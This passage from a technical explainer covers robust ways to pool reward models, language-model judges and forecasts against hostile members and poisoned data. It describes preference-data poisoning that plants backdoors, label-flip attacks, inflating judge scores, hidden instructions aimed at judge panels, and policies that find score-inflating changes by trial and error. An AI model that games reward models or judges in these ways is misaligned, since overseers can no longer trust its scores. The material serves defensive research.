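Afrin and Shihab also limit the damage from a search over K responses. If the errors' tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, and v bounds the spread of the mean's error, the pool overrates the chosen response by an average of at most

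√(2v log K)

plus any constant offset. The chosen response is worse than the best available one by at most twice this amount on average. For normal errors, v is the variance, so with 32 responses the first limit is 2.7 for the panel with shared errors and 1.2 for the other. Searching 1,024 responses instead of 32 multiplies both by only 1.4. But when the search learns from earlier scores, the guarantee holds only if the errors still meet the same conditions given everything the search has already seen. Training a policy against the pool can violate this, and so can a hostile member.

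Outside evidence has its own errors. If another model judges the true quality, its noise looks like an error shared by every member of the pool. Using two judges can cancel this noise, but only if their errors are independent of each other and of the pool's. Two judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they did not agree on which open-ended answers were better.

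Afrin and Shihab tested several pooling rules with five reward models on 120 mathematics problems, each with 32 candidate answers. The mean selected a correct answer 12 times. The minimum, the variance-penalised mean and a weighting based on the members' error covariances each selected one 13 times, and the best single model 9 times. The test could not show which rule was best, partly because the model that wrote the answers got only 3 per cent of them right. Afrin and Shihab did not test the median or include a hostile member. In a separate test, they estimated that a panel of four was worth about 1.5 independent members.

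### Taking the minimum without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the policy's probabilities to fit the preferences directly. The trained policy still implies a reward for each response y,

β log(π(y)/π₀(y))

plus a constant for the prompt. Here π is the trained policy, π₀ is the original one, and β controls how closely π stays to π₀.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) pools policies instead of scores. Its method, PEPO, splits the preference data into disjoint sets, trains a policy on each, and takes the lowest reward that any of these policies implies for each response. Apart from a correction for the prompt constants, the resulting policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of these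 policies gives it. Vyas and colleagues used the same rescaled minimum for copyright protection.

PEPO samples from the pooled distribution by drawing a response from one member, then accepting it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives that response divided by the probability the chosen member gives it. This takes many attempts if the members' distributions hardly overlap, so for most experiments the researchers applied the minimum to one token at a time instead.

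In AlpacaEval 2, a test that compares pairs of answers, the token-by-token version beat the original Llama model 76.1 per cent of the time. Two other methods designed to prevent overoptimisation reached 70.7 and 69.7 per cent. For Mistral, the corresponding figures were 87.2, 82.8 and 72.4 per cent. Ordinary DPO improved at first but got worse with further training. PEPO's results levelled off with three members for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Adding more members to the smaller models' pools made the results worse, because each member then learned from less data.

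Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs data covering only the responses a good policy would give, whereas guarantees for ordinary DPO require data covering the responses of every possible policy. The proof assumes finitely many prompts and responses. Its error bound grows with the number of possible responses, so the bound is far too loose for long texts.

The guarantee also assumes honest preference labels. A hostile member can exploit the rescaling to make a bad response likely, as in Cohen's example of the copyrighted book. Barla and colleagues suggest the system could answer "I do not know" after too many failed attempts, which would prevent this as abstention does in consensus sampling.

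### Reward models that predict distributions

Some reward models predict a distribution of possible scores. The model in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) predicts a set of quantiles, uses the median as the score, and gives responses less influence on training when the predicted interval is wide. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Dorka that optimises the lower quantiles instead.

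Hahami and colleagues also show that several pooling rules are versions of one formula:

−β log(average of exp(−r/β))

The average is over the possible scores r. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance-penalised mean with λ = 1/(2β).

Every finite β still allows a veto if scores have no lower limit. In the example with responses A and B, β = 1 gives A a score of 1.27 and B a score of −7.39. The variance-penalised mean with the matching λ of 0.5 gives A a score of −2.42, which is below every member's score because the five scores include an outlier and are far from normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues warn that this rule can be too pessimistic in this way, and add that with five members the estimated variance has a typical error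 of about 71 per cent.

A safer way to combine several distributional reward models is to limit the hostile members' influence first and apply caution afterwards:

1. Put all the members' quantiles on a common scale.
2. At each probability level, take the median of the members' quantiles, as for any prediction of a single number.
3. Use a low quantile of the pooled distribution, such as the 10 per cent quantile, as the reward.

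Suppose the five scores for A and B are now the means of normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.5. The sound members give a third response, C, a mean of 2.5 and a larger standard deviation of 2. The attacker gives C a mean of 9.

| Response | Pooled median | Pooled 10 per cent quantile |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 0.46 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.36 |
| C | 2.5 | −0.06 |

Selecting by the pooled median would give C, while selecting by the lower quantile gives B, which is less likely to be bad. If one instead pooled the members' distributions linearly first and then took the 10 per cent quantile, the attacker's fifth of the probability would bring B's reward down to −9.

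*DVPO* (2025) averages quantiles across several output layers of a value model instead of taking their median. The value model predicts future reward during training, and its output layers share one network. As with any quantile average, one faulty output layer can shift the result by any amount, and a fault in the shared network affects all the layers.

The pooled lower quantile reflects the uncertainty in the members' individual predictions, but not the disagreement between members. If at most one member is compromised, step 2 can use the second-lowest of the members' lower quantiles instead of the median, which also penalises disagreement.

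### Poisoned preference data

An attacker who cannot alter a reward model may still be able to alter the preference data it learns from. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier studies in which poisoning only 0.5 per cent of the preference data planted a backdoor through DPO, and flipping as few as 0.3 per cent of the labels manipulated models. Training every member of an ensemble on the same data exposes them all to the poisoned labels.

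As with classifiers, training each reward model on a separate part of the data helps only if the poisoned labels are confined to a minority of the parts. Coste and colleagues trained on 46,000 preference pairs, and 0.3 per cent of that is 138. If 138 flipped labels were scattered at random over five parts, they would almost certainly reach every one, so it is safer to keep each annotator's labels together in one part.

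Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, instead remove the pairs whose labels could do the most damage. They study a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are linear in its parameters, apart from a normalising term. Here, flipping a label changes that pair's gradient by a fixed amount, which is larger when the two responses differ more. A defender can therefore calculate each pair's possible impact before training, without knowing which labels are false. If an attacker can flip at most K labels, the defender removes the K pairs with the highest possible impact.

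Removing high-impact pairs also removes genuine information. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs have an impact of 1 and the rest have an impact of 0.1. Flipping the 100 strongest pairs would shift the average gradient by at most 0.01. After their removal, 100 other flips can shift it by only about 0.001, but the paper's general formula allows the removal itself to shift it by up to 0.011. For any dataset, the formula's total limit is at least as high as the largest shift possible without the defence. The method therefore helps only if the removed pairs are similar enough to the rest that losing them does little harm. Yang and colleagues report that it worked best when the attack concentrated on high-impact pairs. They also propose a softer version that reduces these pairs' weight instead of removing them.

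#### Annotators with their own agenda

An annotator may misreport preferences to steer the policy towards their own taste. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one such annotator can make an existing RLHF method perform almost arbitrarily badly. In their example, the annotator exaggerates a preference for a feature that nobody cares about. Without further assumptions, any method that prevents all such manipulation can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of annotators.

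Their alternative fits a separate reward function to each annotator's data, with a range of plausible values for every parameter. It takes the median of each parameter across annotators and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over the medians that the ranges allow. The gain from lying shrinks as each annotator compares more responses, and the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. However, the comparisons per annotator must grow faster than the square of the number of annotators, and the policy must be able to adjust each feature independently. The target is also the annotators' average preference, which a median may miss if a sincere minority has unusual tastes.

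### Panels of language-model judges

Developers also use language models as judges, which score responses according to written instructions. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, studied panels drawn from 13 judges, which scored each response on several qualities. Some judges failed without any attack. The smallest judge's output was unreadable for up to 33 per cent of multilingual prompts in one dataset, and in those cases the software recorded a zero for every quality.

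Their method replaces the mean of the judges' scores with the geometric median. The mean did better with ordinary random noise, but when they corrupted the scores so that some qualities were plausible on their own but not in combination, the median did about 19 per cent better. With 30 per cent of the scores corrupted in this way, a panel of three judges with 38 billion parameters in total beat a single judge with 675 billion by a factor of 1.31. The median gives no protection when at least two of the three judges fail together, which happens in 22 per cent of cases if each fails independently 30 per cent of the time.

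The largest reported advantage, up to a thousandfold, came from an attack that sent scores far outside the permitted range. Rejecting out-of-range scores would stop this attack without a median, because one judge can move the mean of bounded scores only by a limited amount.

*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) takes the median of five judges' scores for each kind of harm. It claims that if two judges are unreliable, the result equals the median of the other three. This is true only if the two unreliable scores fall on opposite sides of that median. If three reliable judges give harm scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and two hostile judges both give 1, the median is 0.3 instead of 0.2. If both hostile judges give 0, the median is 0.1. If the reliable judges disagreed more, two scores of 0 could make a harmful answer look safe.

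An attacker may not need to control any of the judges. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks on language-model judges and gives an example in which a small change to a response raised its score from 9.3 to 10. None of the model families tested was robust against every attack. A policy can find such changes by trial and error during optimisation, and if a change inflates the scores from three judges in a panel of five, it inflates the median too.

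## Testing a pooling rule before relying on it

A pooling rule's guarantee holds only under its assumptions about faults, and a programming error can void it even then. Testing the rule on past cases checks both the assumptions and the software. The tester needs past predictions with known outcomes, the assumed number f of compromised members, and the quantity on which the decision depends, such as the 90 per cent quantile of demand or the class with the highest probability. A test can reveal that a rule is unsafe but cannot prove that it is safe, because an attacker may find a more damaging attack than any the tester tried.

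### The cost on clean data

The first step is to measure how much worse the robust rule scores than the plain average when every model in the pool is sound. Scoring both on the same cases and taking the difference for each case removes the variation that comes from some cases being hard for both. If the average difference over 200 independent cases is 0.02 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.014, which is too large to show which rule is better.

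The scoring rule has to suit the form in which models report their forecasts. The log score and the CRPS need a full distribution, so the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub used the weighted interval score, which needs only quantiles and approximates the CRPS. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* also warns against training a pool on figures that officials later revised, because the revisions can change which members look best. By 3 May 2021, the Hub's researchers had chosen which methods to evaluate, and they scored those methods without changes on forecasts made up to March 2022.

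The next step is to check calibration by counting how often the pool's intervals contain the outcome. With 200 independent cases, the measured coverage of a 90 per cent interval has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so 88 per cent is within sampling error. Only about two of the 200 outcomes should exceed the 99 per cent quantile, so checking the tails takes far more data.

### Replacing members with false reports

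The next test is to replace one member's reports with false ones, then two members', and so on past half, and record how far the decision quantity moves. False reports can differ in spread and shape as well as mean. A very narrow distribution dominates a logarithmic pool, a very wide one can escape trimming by mean, and one split between two extremes can remove the probability from part of a median pool. Past failures are also worth replaying, such as the outlying forecasts that teams sent the Hub because of software errors, wrong assumptions and anomalies in their input data.

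The result also depends on which members the tester replaces. There are 2,380 ways to choose four members from 17, few enough to try them all if each trial is quick. For each number of attackers, the tester should plot the largest shift found rather than the average.

The table gives the expected curves for a large pool whose sound members' values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The attackers all report a value 100σ above the sound average, and the entries are shifts in units of σ:

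| Share of attackers | Mean | Trimmed mean, 20% from each end | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 30 | 17.1 | 0.57 |
| 40% | 40 | 33.7 | 0.97 |
| 60% | 60 | 66.9 | 100 |

The mean rises in a straight line from the first attacker. The trimmed mean barely moves until the attackers outnumber the values trimmed from one end, and then it climbs steeply. If ε is the attackers' share, the median moves to the sound members' quantile at level 0.5/(1 − ε). Its curve therefore bends upwards as ε approaches one half, then jumps to whatever the attackers report. With only a few members, the curves have steps, but the jumps should come in the same places.

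A second plot keeps the number of attackers fixed and increases their distance. The mean again gives a straight line, while the median's curve goes flat. This distinguishes a rule that attackers can move without limit from one whose limit is high only because the sound members disagree. Class probabilities are bounded, so the plot for them shows the share of cases in which the top class changes.

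### Attackers who know the rule

An attacker who knows the rule may do more damage with a small distortion than with a large one. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, attacked distributed training, in which many computers send updates to one model. A corrupt fifth of the computers made small, carefully chosen changes to their updates, which cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by 50 per cent and went undetected by the defences of the time. The attackers do not need to see the other computers' updates. As *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) explains, they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the updates they would have sent honestly, then all send μ − zσ. They choose z based on the numbers of honest and hostile participants.

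The same attack works on a median of predictions. If a fifth of a large pool reports a value 0.32σ above the sound average, the median moves by 0.32σ, exactly as far as if they had reported 100σ. An outlier filter will not catch these reports, because 37.5 per cent of the sound members report even higher values. In the running example, the compromised member moves the median to 1.1 whether it reports 1.2 or 11. The 0.32σ reports move the mean of the large pool by only 0.06σ. The shift in the median is harmless if the sound members nearly agree, but an attacker who repeats it in the same direction creates a bias that averaging over many predictions will not remove.

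The attack should target the whole system, including any scaling, filtering, weighting or final correction, since a correction can magnify the attacker's shift. A search program can adjust the false reports step by step to do the most damage. The tester must check that each false report is valid, with probabilities that sum to 1 and quantiles in the right order. Otherwise the test may measure damage that a simple check on incoming reports would prevent.

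### Faults shared by several members

After choosing faulty members one by one, the tester groups the members by base model, developer and data source, and gives a whole group the same fault.

A small fault shared by every member needs its own test. The test moves the same 1 per cent of each member's draws to a distant value and measures how much the decision quantity changes. A median across members will not remove this fault, because it affects every member in the same way.

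It also helps to compare how much the members disagreed on past cases the pool got wrong with how much they disagreed on cases it got right. If they disagreed no more on the cases it got wrong, disagreement is useless as a warning.

### Removing each member in turn

The last step is to leave out one member at a time. In the running example, removing the compromised member lowers the average of the means from 3.04 to 1.05, while removing any other member changes it by at most 0.54. The median changes by at most 0.05, whichever member is removed.

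When outcomes are available, one can measure whether a member improves the pool. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (Kim, Ray and Reich, 2024) subtracts the pool's score without the member from its score with it, where higher scores are better. A second measure, based on the Shapley value from game theory, averages this difference over every non-empty group of the other members, giving each group size the same total weight. With three members, the gain from adding the first to the second alone counts for a quarter, the gain from adding it to the third alone for a quarter, and the gain from adding it to both for a half. The number of groups roughly doubles with each extra member, so this measure is practical only for pools of fewer than about ten members. *modelimportance* (Kim, Shandross and colleagues, 2026) provides software for both measures.

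Kim, Ray and Reich measured how much each of ten models contributed to pooled forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the 50 US states over 109 weeks, using quantile averaging. Accurate models generally helped the pool most, but five of the ten each made it worse when added to the other nine. An inaccurate model can also be valuable. For deaths in Massachusetts in the week ending 25 December 2021, the pool gained most from the model with the worst score of nine. That model's forecast was the only one that was too high, so it offset the others' errors. Undue influence is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but not to remove it automatically.

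Removing members one at a time can miss a coordinated group. Suppose three sound members report 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and five copies of a compromised model all report 11. The median is 11, and it stays at 11 whichever member the tester removes, so no member appears to have any influence. Removing all five copies together lowers the median to 1.1, so the tester should also remove whole groups, using the ones from the previous test.

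### What the symptoms mean

If the median's curve jumps before half the members are corrupt, some members probably count for more than others. Unequal weights or several members copying one report can cause this. For a trimmed mean, an early jump usually means the designer set f too low. For Krum, the pool may be too small for the number of attackers.

A pool can score well on average even when its tails are poor. Suppose a pool always predicts a standard normal distribution, but in 2 per cent of cases the outcome comes from a normal distribution centred on 5. The pool's average CRPS is only about 0.2 per cent worse than that of a perfect forecast, but outcomes exceed its 99 per cent quantile three times as often as they should. The average log score reveals the problem, because it is worse by about 0.15. Tails are usually poor because the pooling rule discarded a rare but real possibility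 or because every member left it out.

Rising abstention in consensus sampling means either that a compromised member is giving little probability to the others' outputs or that the sound members overlap less than before, for example because the answers have become longer. Removing members helps to distinguish these causes. In the earlier example with three models and four rounds, the algorithm abstains 9 per cent of the time. With s = 1, it almost never abstains if the compromised model is removed, but it abstains 96 per cent of the time if one of the sound models is removed instead. If no removal helps much, the sound models probably overlap too little.

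When models agree closely on wrong answers, the likely cause is something they share, such as a base model or a misleading source, or an input that fools them all. Switching to another robust pooling rule will not help, so the pool needs different models or outside evidence.

### A cautionary case: CrossMax

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tried to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes designed to cause mistakes. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer of a neural network and treated these classifiers as members. An attack that fooled the last layer left most of the earlier ones almost unaffected. The network also received each picture at four resolutions with random noise. Their pooling rule, CrossMax, works on the members' scores for each class:

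1. Subtract each member's highest score from all its scores, so that its top class gets 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest value that any member now gives it.
3. Take the median for each class, or the third-highest value if the members are layers of one network, and choose the class with the highest result.

The first step ensures that a member can't dominate by adding a constant to its scores, and the second is meant to stop a class from winning because of one outlier.

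The test used AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, which could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Under attack, the best pool without adversarial training classified about 72 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures and 48 per cent of CIFAR-100 pictures correctly. The best results on the public leaderboard were 74 and 43 per cent, both with adversarial training.

The paper's own results give reasons for caution. The CIFAR-10 figure came from 128 pictures, so its margin of error was about 8 percentage points. For CIFAR-100, the paper also reports 37 per cent accuracy after the second attack. The 48 per cent apparently came from running the classifier again on the attacked pictures with new random noise. In a separate test with ten ordinary networks and half the permitted change, the median alone was right 4 per cent of the time and CrossMax 22 per cent. CrossMax with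 its two subtractions in the opposite order scored 0 per cent. Because rescaling the same members' scores had such a large effect, the rule may have made the attack fail without making the classifier much safer.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, found that this was largely the case. Many attacks use the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error. Under gradient masking, pictures that fool the classifier exist close to the original, but the gradient does not lead to them. Zhang and colleagues traced the masking to CrossMax and the added randomness. For each class, a median passes on the gradient of only one or two members' scores, and a small change to the picture can change which members these are. Random noise also makes the gradient unreliable. With an attack adapted to the defence, accuracy fell from 61.8 to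 10.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9 to 13.6 per cent on CIFAR-100.

Those are corrected figures. The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but its attack had a bug, which Fort (2025) describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited each round's change relative to the previous round's picture instead of the original, so the total change could grow from the permitted 8 to 160. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake.

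Fort also objects that they attacked a weaker demonstration version. With a larger network and a correctly limited attack, he measured a preliminary accuracy above 20 per cent on CIFAR-100, which is higher than 13.6 per cent but less than half of the accuracy originally reported. He adds that some successful attacks changed what people saw, because an audience shown two of the altered pictures and a short list of classes chose the same wrong classes as the model. Two pictures are too few to show how often this happens.

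Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found the same problem in their own models, which resisted standard gradient attacks surprisingly well because of gradient masking. They placed a small image-cleaning network in front of each classifier, trained it very briefly, and combined three such models by choosing one at random for each query. On CIFAR-10, a version with adversarially trained classifiers was 90.8 per cent accurate under AutoAttack but only 18.2 per cent accurate under an adaptive attack. AutoAttack's version for randomised models, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan had used for their main results, uses only gradient attacks, so masking can defeat all of them.

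Two checks would catch many such errors. First, if the tester allows unlimited changes to the picture, accuracy must fall to chance or below. If it doesn't, the attack is too weak. Second, the tester should compare every finished picture with the original to confirm that the changes stay within the limit. To get around masking, an attacker can average gradients over many random draws and compute them through a smoother pooling rule, such as the mean, then test the resulting picture on the real pool.

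### Attacks on the input and attacks on members

CrossMax was tested against an attacker who changes the picture that every member receives. The attacker does not need to control any member, and one change can fool most of them at once, so a guarantee that requires f < n/2 does not apply. A hidden instruction in a document that every judge on a language-model panel reads is the same kind of attack.

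The median version of CrossMax offers protection against hostile members. After the first step, no value is above 0. If more than half the members rank cat first, more than half the values for cat are 0, so its median is 0 and no other class can beat it. In the earlier example, where three sound members favoured cat with different confidence and two attackers were certain of dog, the coordinate-wise median chose dog, but this version of CrossMax chooses cat. The version that takes the third-highest value is weaker, because any three hostile members can raise a class's score to 0 and force a tie, however many sound members there are.

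A test should therefore report these two results separately. For the first, the tester replaces members' reports while keeping the input fixed. For the second, the tester keeps all the members sound, changes their common input, and plots accuracy against the size of the change. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, say that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks on the input. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about ensembles that rely on transforming the input.

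### Choosing a rule

The table lists a rule to test first for each combination of prediction and fault:

| Form of prediction | Assumed fault | Rule to test first |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of one number | Members honest but miscalibrated, with a reliable record | Correct the members, average them, then correct the pool |
| Distribution of one number | Fewer than half hostile | Median at each quantile level |
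| Distribution of one number | A few outliers among mostly sound members | Huber pool, with the cutoff chosen on clean data |
| Joint distribution of several quantities | Fewer than half hostile | W1 median |
| Class probabilities, to choose a class | Hostile minority, sound members mostly agree on the class | Majority vote |
| Class probabilities, to estimate probabilities | At most f hostile, sound members similar | Trimmed mean or geometric median |
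| Text or images from generative models | At least s sound models that overlap, and harms nobody can detect | Consensus sampling |
| Reward-model scores | At most f hostile, fewer than half | Median of aligned scores, or the (f + 1)th lowest for more caution |
| Any of these | Poisoned training data from a few sources | Separate training data for each member, then a vote or median |
| Any of these | A fault shared by most members, or an altered common input | No pooling rule is enough: use more robust members or outside evidence |
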